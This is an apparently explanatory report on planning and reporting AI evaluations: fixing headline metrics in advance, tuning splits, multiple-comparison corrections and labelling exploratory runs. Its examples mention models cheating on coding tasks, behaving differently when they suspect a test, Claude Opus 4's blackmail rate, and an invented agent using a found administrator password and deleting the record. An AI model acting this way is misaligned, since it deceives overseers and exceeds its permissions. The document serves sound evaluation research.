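Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 coding tasks honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 50. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 44% if evaluators drop those ten tasks. All three rules have defenders, since the shortcuts show some skill and evaluators can't tell whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly. An evaluator who chooses a rule after seeing the results can move the score by up to ten points.

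Some models also write during a test that they are probably being tested. The Network asks evaluators to report this with the results and discuss how it affects the results. Evaluators who plan to exclude such runs from the headline metric should record that before the freeze, because the exclusion can change the result. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate, for example, differed sharply between runs it described as real and runs it described as a test.

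### A headline definition for the invented agent

With these choices made, the definition fits in one paragraph. The version numbers and the threshold are as invented as the agent.

> The headline metric is the share of the 200 scenarios in list A in which version 2.3 of the agent commits a violation, meaning it takes at least one out-of-scope action. The agent runs in harness 1.4.0 at customer settings, with safeguards on and a limit of 60 minutes. Judge model J, using marking prompt 3, decides whether an action is out of scope. Tampering with the test environment, its logs or the judge also counts as out of scope. The evaluators run each scenario once and don't look at any scores until they have finished all 200. A refusal does not count as a violation. At the time limit, the judge scores what the agent has done. If the infrastructure reports a failure, the evaluators repeat the scenario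 up to twice, and if it still fails, they count it as a violation. They report the share with a 95% Wilson interval. If the upper limit is below 8%, the company may release the agent with its current permissions. Otherwise, a person must approve each use of an account.

Counting a lost scenario as a violation is harsh on the agent, but it removes any temptation to lose the inconvenient ones.

Before freezing the plan, the evaluators can calculate how many violations this rule allows. Eight violations in 200 give an upper limit of 7.7% and nine give 8.3%, so the agent passes with eight or fewer. The first scorer counted six violations and the second counted nine, so the agent passes only on the first scorer's count. If the plan had not named the scorer, whoever chose one afterwards would have decided whether the agent was released.

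The number of runs matters just as much, because an agent that the company would be happy to release would usually fail a small test. An agent with a true violation rate of 3% has an 85% chance of passing this test. It would pass 42% of the time with 100 scenarios, where only two violations would be allowed, and 22% of the time with 50, where none would be. An agent with a true rate of 8% passes the full test less than 2% of the time. The Network recommends using this kind of calculation, known as a power analysis, to choose the number of items.

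These probabilities assume that the evaluators stop at 200 scenarios. Suppose they instead check the results after 50, 100 and 150 as well, and stop as soon as the upper limit drops below 8%. The agent with a true rate of 8% now has four chances to pass by luck, and its probability of passing rises from 1.8% to 4.2%. Evaluators may have good reasons to look early, for instance if runs are expensive, but then the plan has to state when they will look and set a stricter limit for each look. Vaccaro lists the number of samples per condition among the choices that researchers can exploit. This one is particularly tempting with AI agents, since another 50 runs may take only an afternoon.

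### Tuning without contaminating the result

Few evaluators can write a good prompt, harness and marking guide without trying them out. The trouble starts when they try them out on the tasks they later report. They keep whatever happened to work on those tasks, including whatever worked by luck. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

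- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for experimenting by hand and reading what the model does
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts, parameters and other settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which evaluators use only for the final result and do not look at while tuning

A footnote describes the percentages as a rule of thumb. The absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets is usually what matters, so an evaluator with a very large supply of tasks does not need to use 70–80% of them for tuning.

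The caveat deserves more prominence than a footnote. If the evaluators of the invented agent split their 200 scenarios as suggested, they would have about 50 left for the headline, and an agent with a true rate of 3% would pass only 22% of the time. They would do better to write about 60 extra scenarios for tuning and keep all 200 for the result. The suggested proportions are meant for capability tests, where tuning can change the score a lot. An evaluator measuring a rare behaviour at customer settings has much less to tune and needs many more scenarios for the final count.

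Even if the tuning and evaluation sets have no items in common, they may still be too similar. If the 200 scenarios are variations on 20 basic plots, and each plot appears in both sets, a prompt that suits the plots will do well on both. Keeping all the variations of a plot in the same set would avoid this. Evaluators can also use the evaluation set only once. If they dislike the result and adjust the prompt, the evaluation set has become a second tuning set, and they need new tasks for the headline result.

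The Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final configuration. They should also label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final run. Without labels, evaluators reading the transcripts six months later cannot tell whether a low score came from the real test or from a broken prototype. Evaluators can also use the exploratory set to check that the model scores roughly what its developer or other evaluators have reported. A large discrepancy may mean that the provider is serving a degraded version, which evaluators want to discover before the freeze.

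For more detail on the split, the Network refers readers to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The protocol describes a checklist that the institute's research teams share. They establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, run a pilot study and avoid data leakage by keeping information about the final test out of the tuning. They also report negative results to one another, partly so that nobody repeats a failed experiment.

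Both documents recommend keeping tuning and testing separate. The Network gives proportions and a list of records to keep, while the AI Security Institute is mainly worried that evaluators will draw out too little of a model's abilities. It cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Its checklist includes fixing egregious failures and "exhausting prompt techniques" that might help. This is sensible advice for finding out what a model can do, but it doesn't tell evaluators when to stop, because nobody can try every possible prompt.

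### When the headline is a maximum

For some decisions, the average is the wrong metric. A government assessing whether a model could help attack a power grid cares about what a capable attacker would get out of it, not what an ordinary user gets on the first try. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST recognises this in its draft guidance on benchmark tests, writing that high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". NIST still lists how to distinguish such performance from average reliability as an open research question.

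A maximum score can be a legitimate headline if evaluators write down in advance which attempts they will make, the budget for those attempts and the rule for selecting the winner. They then rerun the winning configuration on tasks that were not used to select it, and report that second result.

Suppose evaluators compare 12 configurations on 150 tuning tasks, and all 12 have a true success rate of 30%. As with the ten equivalent prompts, chance will raise the top score, this time to about 36%. Rerunning the winner on unseen tasks should remove the extra six points. If one configuration really is better than the rest, its advantage remains in the rerun, and the evaluators can justifiably claim it. But the rerun is less precise, because with 50 unseen tasks, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

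Pass@5 also takes a maximum, but it needs no such rerun. It counts the best of five attempts at each task by definition, and an attacker with five attempts would benefit from the same luck. The 12 configurations do need a rerun because the attacker will use one of them on new targets, where luck on the tuning tasks doesn't carry over.

Evaluators cannot always list their attempts in advance, because a good red-teamer writes each prompt in response to the last answer. They can still fix the procedure. For example, they might allow 40 hours of work by two people and a set number of model calls, then choose the configuration with the highest tuning score. Vaccaro allows such staged designs if researchers write the decision rules first. In her example, researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, and switch to harder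 items from a backup set if it exceeds 90%.

The budget should also depend on the decision. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation to model malicious actors who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. The best result evaluators find in 40 hours shows roughly what an attacker with similar skills could achieve in the same time. A longer search might find more, so the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

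The same procedure works for bad behaviour. The evaluators of the invented agent could have made "the violation rate at the worst of these five levels of pressure" their headline, chosen the worst level on one set of scenarios and measured its rate on another. Vaccaro suggests something similar in answer to the objection that any single specification is arbitrary. She says researchers can preregister a set of models, prompts and parameter ranges, along with a rule for combining the results, such as a worst-case summary. When many of the conditions are nearly equal, though, the worst observed result is still partly due to chance, so a rerun helps here too.

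### Two templates for the plan

Evaluators do not have to invent the form of the plan themselves. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for AI evaluations in general, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized teams. It has six phases:

1. Goals and objectives: the team states why it is evaluating, what system it will test and how much uncertainty it can accept.
2. Evaluation design: it selects the methods and specifies the analysis.
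3. Project plan: it writes the plan, circulates it for comment and, at step 3.2, registers it in a repository that stamps the date.
4. Data collection: it sets up the experiment, runs pilots, collects the full data and cleans them.
5. Data analysis: it explores the data, performs the planned analysis and checks its assumptions.
6. Conclusions and review: it draws conclusions, reviews the process and, at step 6.4, completes the registration with a final report that explains every deviation from the plan.

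Carro and colleagues consider steps 3.2 and 6.4 the desirable minimum. The first registration may be private or public, and the second lets readers compare what the team did with what it had planned.

They call the main result of an evaluation an "estimator", which is close to a headline metric, and they apply the idea even to red teaming. In their view, red teaming should estimate a risk from the probability and impact of the problems, rather than find as many problems as possible. They also want teams to define success before collecting data, for example as an acceptable width for the confidence interval. The evaluators of the invented agent could have set a maximum of six percentage points, which their interval of 1.4% to 6.4% would have met at five points wide.

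PREP-Eval nevertheless allows changes after registration. It places pilots in phase 4 and tells teams to adjust the protocol if the pilots reveal problems. At step 5.1 it also invites them to adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the full data. Carro and colleagues want teams to document such changes, but a metric adjusted at step 5.1 no longer qualifies as a headline metric fixed in advance. A team that wants a headline metric fixed in advance should finish its pilots before step 3.2 and treat step 5.1 as a source of exploratory results.

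The protocol also does not require a single main metric. In one of its examples, a team compares two face recognition systems on five measures, across groups defined by race, gender and age, and under varying lighting and movement. The team wants to know whether the new system is better or worse on each of these dimensions. With so many comparisons, some will probably look significant by chance, and the team would still have to say which of them it will base the purchase on.

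Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases. They applied it to five existing studies after the fact and made up the sixth. The examples therefore show that the forms can accommodate many kinds of evaluation, but not how the protocol works for a team under a deadline. They advise against using the protocol for evaluations with very short timelines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with well-established methods.

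Vaccaro designed a narrower, stricter template for behavioural experiments on AI agents. It covers most of the items above: exact versions, verbatim prompts, the primary outcome, the statistical test, the rule for interpreting it and the criteria for excluding runs. Researchers using it label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory. If they plan to check whether a finding holds across several prompts or models, they list them all beforehand and report the results for each. They also state whether they will share raw outputs and code, and confirm that data collection has not begun.

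Vaccaro's most useful addition is the pilot history, in which researchers disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested during development and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is not necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have chosen that prompt because it produced the expected pattern. Without the disclosure, a researcher could try any number of prompts, register only the one that gave the desired result and present the repeat as a clean test. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about the pilots, but argues that a written statement makes lying riskier, especially if researchers also share their raw outputs.

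The pilot history and the three-way split complement each other. A reader who knows about the fifteen prompts will suspect that the score is partly luck. A fresh evaluation set removes most of that luck, but not the effect of deliberately choosing the situation. If evaluators tried fifteen scenarios and kept the type in which the agent behaved worst, fresh scenarios of that type will also produce a high rate of bad behavior, and readers can learn how the type was chosen only from the pilot history.

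### What NIST asks for

NIST announced its draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The final version does not appear to have come out by August 2026, and the Network's July guidance still cites the initial public draft. In August, NIST asked for comments on a separate draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments.

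The voluntary practices in AI 800-2 fall into three groups: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that evaluators should first document what they want to measure and how they will use the result. For each benchmark, they should record whether it measures the capability of interest directly or is only a proxy for it. The draft treats internet access during a test as an especially important setting, because a model may look up the answers. It also recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers.

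Researchers at Princeton University broadly welcomed the draft but thought it too focused on capability. They wanted several runs per task as a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They ran each task five times in their own experiments, because an agent that always fails on the same tasks and one that fails unpredictably can have the same accuracy. A headline metric for reliability therefore needs repeated runs to be planned from the start. With one run of each scenario, as in the invented example, evaluators can estimate how often the agent oversteps across similar scenarios, but not whether it would overstep again in the same six.

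The practices the Princeton researchers discuss don't require an evaluator to register the plan or name a single headline metric. An evaluator could document the objective, settings and uncertainty as the draft recommends, and still choose the headline number after the runs.

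## How should diagnostic and exploratory results be labelled, and what can be concluded from them?

A headline metric fixed in advance covers only some of the runs. In the invented example, 200 of the 1,400 runs produced the headline result. In the other 1,200, the evaluators turned the safeguards off or put the agent under pressure. They need to label those runs too, and to make sure that anyone else who writes the summary keeps the labels.

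### Labelling runs when they start

Evaluators should tag each run when they launch it, recording whether it is headline, diagnostic or exploratory, what question it should answer and which element it changes. If they wait until they have seen the result, they may be tempted to remember a bad headline run as a practice run, or a lucky search result as a planned test. Counting every untagged run as exploratory gives people a reason to tag. A new analysis of old transcripts, such as a second scorer's count, needs its own tag, with the date someone decided to do it.

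Results with different labels go in separate tables, each with its own denominators, and are not pooled into one total. The label and the condition also belong in the abstract, the summary, the captions and the charts, because many readers read only those parts. People often copy a chart without its caption, so the condition is safest in the text that labels each bar.

Evaluators should also list the arms they ran and dropped, with the number of runs, any results they saw and the reason for stopping. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly asks evaluators to log each change they make while refining a protocol.

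### A model layout

These tables set out the invented example in this way. They include two further invented arms that the evaluators started and dropped.

*Headline result: agent version 2.3, customer settings, safeguards on*

| Violations | Rate | 95% interval | Release rule in the plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% | Upper limit below 8% | Met |

*Diagnostic variants: one planned change each*

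| Change | Violations | Comparison with the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Second scorer, same transcripts | 9 of 200 | The scorers disagree on 5 transcripts; the upper limit would be 8.3% |
| Safeguards off, same scenarios | 22 of 200 | 8.0 points higher (95% interval 3.8 to 12.2) |

*Exploratory arms: conditions chosen to look for problems*

| Condition | Violations | History |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, rungs 1 to 5 | 4, 10, 24, 60 and 92, each of 200 | Declared a search before the first run |
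| Instructions in French | 1 of 60 | Dropped to save money for the pressure series |
| Forged email from a manager | 19 of 35 | Dropped because the harness showed the agent the marking guide |

The diagnostic table compares each variant with the headline result, because a diagnostic is useful only as a comparison. Both safeguard settings use the same scenarios, so the evaluators can compare them scenario by scenario. Suppose that, out of 200 scenarios, the agent overstepped in 18 only with safeguards off and in 2 only with safeguards on. The difference in overstepping rates is (18 − 2)/200, or 8.0 percentage points, and its standard error is √(18 + 2 − (18 − 2)²/200)/200, or about 2.2 points.

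Comparing the run counts with the log also shows whether any runs are missing from the report. The three tables account for 200 + 200 + 1,000 + 60 + 35 = 1,495 runs (the second scorer needed no new ones). If the log contains 1,700 runs, 205 are missing.

The summary on the first page could then read:

> The agent overstepped its scope in 6 of 200 scenarios at customer settings (3.0%; 95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%), which meets the release rule. A second scorer found 9 violations in the same transcripts, a count that would not have met the rule. In an exploratory search, the agent overstepped in 92 of 200 scenarios at the harshest of five levels of pressure.

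### What evaluators can claim from each

Evaluators can use a headline result to state only the rate defined by its estimand. They can't apply the invented agent's 3% rate to version 2.4, or to customers who work under much tighter deadlines than the scenarios represent.

A diagnostic variant helps explain the headline result (the run with safeguards off) or shows how far to trust it (the second scorer). If people read the five disputed transcripts and conclude that all nine violations were real, the evaluators should still report six as the headline, because the plan named the first scorer. They should state next to it that this scorer missed some violations. The company would then have a good reason to be more cautious than its rule requires, and the plan doesn't oblige anyone to release the product.

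An exploratory arm can show that a behaviour occurs and suggest a hypothesis about its cause. It can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often customers create situations as harsh as rung 5. Finding few violations in an exploratory arm is also weak evidence that the agent is safe. For example, one violation in 60 French runs gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 8.9% for the violation rate, so the agent could be safer in French than in English or considerably worse.

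### Testing several things at once

If there are no real effects, four independent diagnostic comparisons at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. The FDA calls this problem multiplicity, and its guidance on multiple endpoints therefore focuses on planning the primary and secondary endpoints. A sponsor that wants to use a secondary endpoint as evidence of an additional effect should include it in advance in the statistical analysis plan.

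The simplest remedy, Bonferroni's correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's correction is less severe and gives the same protection. Evaluators sort the p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the first with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. They stop at the first p-value above its threshold and treat that result and all later ones as not significant.

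In fixed-order testing, evaluators set the order of the tests in the plan, run each test at the full 5% significance level, and stop at the first one that is not significant.

Suppose the plan for the invented agent had listed four diagnostic comparisons in the order below.

| Change, in planned order | p-value | Holm's limit | Passes Holm | Passes fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 0.0004 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
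| Different harness | 0.030 | 0.025 | No | Yes |
| Instructions in Spanish | 0.200 | 0.05 | No | No |
| Longer time limit | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes | Not tested |

Both methods accept two differences, but not the same two. Bonferroni's limit of 0.0125 would accept only the first difference, and three would pass with no correction. Testing in a fixed order suits a plan with clear priorities, although a failure early in the list blocks everything after it. The dapagliflozin trial had a similar rule, which is why its strong kidney result could not support a formal claim. If evaluators set the order after seeing the p-values, they can put the small ones first, and the fixed order no longer corrects for multiple comparisons. Holm's correction is better when no comparison should obviously come first.

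Holm's method keeps the chance of wrongly accepting any difference to at most 5%. Suppose k of the m changes make no difference. Before the method wrongly accepts the first of these, it can have accepted at most the m − k real differences, so its limit at that point is at most 0.05/k. An error therefore requires at least one of the k p-values to fall below 0.05/k, and the chance of this is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%. This holds even if the tests are not independent, which matters when they share scenarios.

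Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, used four criteria registered in advance to test a model that reads reports of clinical trials, and counted the test as a success only if the model met all four. Requiring all four makes a lucky success less likely, so this plan needs no correction for multiple tests, which it would need if meeting any one criterion were enough. Li calls the four criteria the primary analysis, the other registered analyses secondary and the unregistered ones exploratory.

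An evaluator who quotes an uncorrected exploratory p-value as proof gives up FDA's justification for leaving exploratory results uncorrected.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels a model clears and how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

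With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it. The two results have different estimands, and either could legitimately be the headline. A researcher comparing companies needs the Standard figure, while a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own features may care more about the Adapter figure.

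The two famous numbers also come from different settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Each famous number is the highest of six scores, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the harness with the choice of effort. This hardly changes the conclusion here, since the Adapter is far ahead in every row. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

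The missing label was more misleading when people compared models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in a sentence that doesn't name the harness. News reports, including TNW's by its own admission, then compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already explained the importance of the harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which is about Sol. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, an improvement still large enough for a headline.

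ARC Prize now intends to report results from both harnesses on its leaderboard and label each condition clearly. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own code. The people in the comparison group had no such tools, so ARC Prize describes Astra's results in this set-up as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The Adapter changes several things at once, so it is a poor diagnostic of the gap. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) breaks the gap into its parts for another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four of the games.

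| Harness | Old turns | Invites the model to take notes | Sends back earlier reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| First variant | Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Second variant | Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Adapter | Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them raised the score in all four games, by 54 points on average. The effects of the later steps are much less certain, because only one run counted for each game and harness. In one game, Lencevicius replaced a run of the second variant that had scored 71 with one that scored 18. If the earlier run counted instead, the gain from sending back the reasoning would shrink from about 36 points to 22. Two runs of that game in the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also picked the four games because they had a large published gap between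 the harnesses. The experiment supports the claim that summarising helps in games like these, but not a precise estimate of how much each step contributed.

Lencevicius also noticed that the first variant produced unusable replies more often just after a summary, in 3.4% of calls compared with 1.3% elsewhere. Two failures already in the data had prompted the question, and the paper reports the pattern as "a lead, not a finding".

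### A trend that changed direction

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how fast the price of using AI models is falling after adjusting for their improving quality. In the abstract of the first version, dated 1 September 2026, Zhu wrote that the price per completed task had stopped falling. This was plausible because newer models cost less per token but use more tokens to finish a task.

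The evidence was weak. Zhu's method compares prices within a moving window of several months, and the direction of the result depended on the window's length. In the revised version, a 7-month window shows log prices rising by 0.79 per year, which means prices more than double (95% interval from a 15% fall to a nearly sixfold rise). The 13-month window specified in the plan shows log prices falling by 0.48 per year, or a price fall of about 38% (95% interval from a 77% fall to an 86% rise).

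The two estimates also cover different periods. A longer window needs more months of data before its first result, so the 7-month series starts in September 2025 and the 13-month series in March 2026. The real trend may have changed between those dates. But for both series, Zhu applied token counts measured once, in July or August 2026, to all the earlier months.

In the first version, Zhu chose the window by a rule stated beforehand about how many monthly changes a window must contain, not simply because it gave the more exciting answer. The rule excluded the 13-month series, in which the sign was reversed. The body of the paper disclosed the exclusion and the reversal, but the abstract left them out. The revision withdraws the result. A better abstract for the first version would have called the result exploratory and reported both signs.

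The paper's main result held up better, although its size changed. The quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, compared with 7% if one follows only the prices of existing models. After seeing August's figure, Zhu chose July as the end of the period because August's prices came from a different kind of source.

One of Zhu's diagnostics shows why a headline result needs diagnostics. The quality adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and six of the benchmarks failed a check for signs that models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six slowed the estimated annual price fall by 0.40 to 0.51 in logarithms under two ways of handling measurement error, and by 0.17 under the pre-specified one, with an interval that included zero. Checking only the ranking of models would have missed this change, because the rankings with and without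 the six benchmarks had a correlation of 0.998.

### Three tiers in practice

A study of document search comes closest to the layout recommended above. Some AI systems answer questions by first searching a collection of documents for relevant passages. Mangla (2026), in *Upgrade the Retriever First*, asked whether it is worth paying a language model to add a title, summary and keywords to every passage, or whether the free section headings do just as well. Mangla published the plan before building the first search index, though not in an outside registry, and sorted the results into three tiers:

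- confirmatory results, which answer the plan's main hypotheses, with Holm's correction within each group of tests
- pre-specified secondary results, which the plan or a later amendment names as secondary
- exploratory results, which include everything else

In the main results table, a heading above each group of rows gives the tier, so a reader sees it before the numbers. A pilot study counts as exploratory because Mangla published the study's plan after its results. The confirmatory sample excludes all of the pilot's papers and questions.

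With the default search method, the paid additions improved the search by 5.5 points on a set of research papers. On a set of software documents, the gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 5.1. This counted as a difference under the plan's rule, but the Holm-adjusted p-value was 0.057. Mangla reports in the abstract that the gain was not significant after the correction, which is more cautious than the plan required.

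The title makes a stronger claim. Its advice to upgrade the retriever (the search method) before paying for the additions depends on a comparison between search methods, and Mangla's scheme classes every such comparison as exploratory. The free headings with either of two stronger methods beat the paid additions with the default method by 3.4 to 6.3 points. The advice may well be right, and the abstract mentions exploratory analyses, but a company about to spend money on it should know that the plan's confirmatory tests addressed a different question.

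### When nobody runs the planned test

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification*, had a good plan but did not carry out its main test. They asked whether a system that searches documents leaks more personal information when a question about somebody includes a cultural stereotype. Their registered main measure was the leak rate in answers to summary requests after a safety model, Llama-Guard-3, had screened those answers. Instead, they requested the personal information directly and measured leaks before any screening.

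That changed the estimand, because a leak that a guard would catch never reaches the user. Li and colleagues therefore report no confirmatory result, and their title begins with "Exploratory". They state in the abstract that they never ran the planned measure, and they list all eight deviations from the plan in an appendix.

The labels prevented at least one false discovery. Among people with Latin American names, the stereotyped questions produced a leak rate 10 points lower than the neutral ones, the opposite of what had been predicted. The p-value was 0.006, below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0125 for four cultures. On closer inspection, 17 of 20 supposed name leaks only repeated the name in the question. The neutral questions had also used just three phrases, which happened to produce an unusually high leak rate. With seven new phrases, the difference disappeared.

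Li and colleagues found no significant increase in leaks of emails, phone numbers, addresses and identity numbers in any of the four cultures. They call this "no detection" rather than "no effect", because with 80 questions per culture they could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. They would probably have missed a five-point rise in the leak rate. They also call this measure their headline, which is inconsistent because they turned to it after the planned one had failed. A reader skimming for the word "headline" could mistake it for the registered result.

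### Promoting an exploratory result

Evaluators can turn an exploratory finding into a headline result by writing a new plan and then collecting fresh data. In the invented example, the agent overstepped in 12% of scenarios on rung 3, compared with 3% at customer settings. To confirm that this kind of pressure matters, the evaluators would define the pressure exactly, write new scenarios and name the comparison as the headline metric before running anything.

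They should expect a smaller effect on a fresh run, because the first result may have been partly luck. If the true rates are 3% without pressure and 12% under pressure, a test with 200 separate scenarios in each condition has about a 93% chance of finding a significant difference. If the true rate under pressure is 7.5%, the chance drops to about 52%. It is sensible to plan for the smaller effect by using more scenarios.

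The old runs can't count towards the new result, and rerunning the old scenarios isn't enough either if some of them happen to favour the hypothesis. Li's test of the model that reads clinical trials was a borderline case because it was the second registered use of the same public test questions, and three design choices drew on results from the first. Li disclosed all three and used other data to choose the training settings and the calibration, so the reuse probably did little harm, but completely new questions would have removed the doubt.

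Researchers can also promote a result to confirmatory by testing it on a new model. Lencevicius found that an AI agent whose harness dropped old messages succeeded in 15 of 200 episodes when it could not look up a lost fact again, and in all 200 when it could. The paper then describes a second plan, written before any output from another company's model existed. That model succeeded in none of 200 episodes without the lookup and in all 200 with it. Lencevicius labels this second result a replication and keeps it out of the confirmatory tests, although a less cautious researcher could have called it confirmatory for the second model.

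### Searching freely for danger

One might object that this approach suits benchmarks but not safety work, because a red-teamer looking for dangerous behaviour has to follow hunches and can't specify an attack that nobody has thought of yet. The International Network's guidance is little help here because it doesn't cover red-team testing.

Labelling a result as exploratory restricts only what people can claim from it. A red-teamer can still try anything, provided they log the attempts as exploratory and record how many they made. There is also a danger that a company dismisses an alarming result as "merely exploratory". The label means that the evaluators don't know how often the behaviour occurs, so it is no reason to assume that the behaviour is rare.

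Suppose that during the pressure series the invented agent once found an administrator's password in a log file, used it, and deleted the record. One confirmed case proves that the agent can do this. If requiring human approval for account access costs $50,000 a year and would prevent an incident costing $20 million, it is worth the money if the yearly chance of such an incident is above 0.25% (50,000/20,000,000). The search doesn't measure that chance. But after seeing the act once, the company would need good evidence to put the chance below 0.25%, so it should require approval now and keep the requirement in place while it investigates.

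The evaluators first check the transcript and the system logs to confirm that the agent performed the act and that neither a harness fault nor an instruction in the prompt explains it. They then repeat the same condition, perhaps 50 times, to see whether the act recurs. If it does, they change one element at a time, such as the deadline or the visible password, to learn what triggers it. These are diagnostic runs. To estimate how often customers would encounter the behaviour, the evaluators need a new headline plan and a fresh sample of scenarios that reflects real use.

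A clean result in that last test may still not justify lifting the precaution. If the agent never repeats the act in 300 representative runs, the 95% upper limit on the act's rate is about 3/300, or 1%. For a product that handles 100,000 tasks a month, that would be up to 1,000 such acts a month. The company would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the limit to ten a month, which is still too many if the act is sufficiently harmful.

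## When may the plan change, and what must the amendment record?

Evaluators may amend a frozen plan when they find that a task is broken, that the plan has no rule for something that happened, or that it specifies the wrong thing. The amendment should record the date, the reason, and which results they had already seen. Any difference between the original plan and what they did is a deviation, whether or not an amendment covers it, and the final report should list every deviation. The amendment trail consists of the original plan and all later amendments and deviations, in order, with nothing overwritten.

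### What the evaluators had seen

Suppose the evaluators of the invented agent want to change the rule for timeouts. Under the frozen plan, the judge scores whatever the agent has done by the 60-minute limit, so a run that stops there without a violation counts as safe. The new rule would exclude timed-out runs from the count. How this change affects the headline result depends on what the evaluators know when they make it.

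| Results seen before the change | Rule for the headline |
|---|---|
| None | New rule |
| Pilot runs on other scenarios | New rule, with the pilot results disclosed |
| Scores for some of the 200 scenarios | Old rule, or the new rule on scenarios nobody has scored yet |
| The headline result | Old rule, with the new rule's result beside it |

If the evaluators have seen nothing, no result can have influenced them, and the only question is whether the new rule is better.

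Pilot runs can influence the choice of rule, but chance results in those runs don't carry over to fresh scenarios. Lu and Yan (2026) organised part of *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* this way, in a study of programs that detect unusual graphs, such as molecules with an odd structure. Pilot experiments on four detectors suggested that such programs miss many structural changes. Lu and Yan then tested the remaining eight detectors, using criteria they had set before those eight produced any structural results.

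Their other main comparison has no such separation. In it, the average score rises by 5.12 points when researchers use the test answers to choose which saved version of a detector to report. That average covers all 12 detectors, including the four whose pilot results had suggested the idea. This probably matters little, since those four would need an average gain of more than 15 points for the other eight to show none.

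When part of the headline run is complete, it matters which part of the output people have looked at. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026; not the Singh of "The Leaderboard Illusion") describes a useful rule for this stage. During an experiment, Singh checked only whether jobs were running properly and the expected files were present and intact. Singh looked at accuracy only after the full set of files had passed validation. An evaluator who follows this rule can restart a crashed job, or notice that many runs are timing out, without learning which timeout rule would help the agent.

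Once evaluators know the headline result, their choice about whether to exclude timed-out runs is no longer neutral. Suppose the judge had found nine violations in the 200 runs, three of them in runs that later timed out. Nine is one more than the company's release rule allows, so the agent fails. Leaving out 12 timed-out runs, including those three, gives 6 violations in 188 runs and an upper limit of 6.8%. That is below the required 8%, so the agent passes. Even an honest evaluator who knows that the agent has just failed will find the arguments for excluding timeouts more persuasive than one who doesn't.

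### Severity and validity

The effect of a change matters as well as its timing. The psychologist Daniël Lakens, in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), asks how a deviation affects the severity of a test and the validity of the conclusion. A test is severe if it would probably show a claim to be wrong when the claim is wrong. The release test is fairly severe, because an agent with a true violation rate of 8% would almost always fail it. If the evaluators can choose the timeout rule after reading the scores, such an agent has an extra way to pass, so a pass is weaker evidence.

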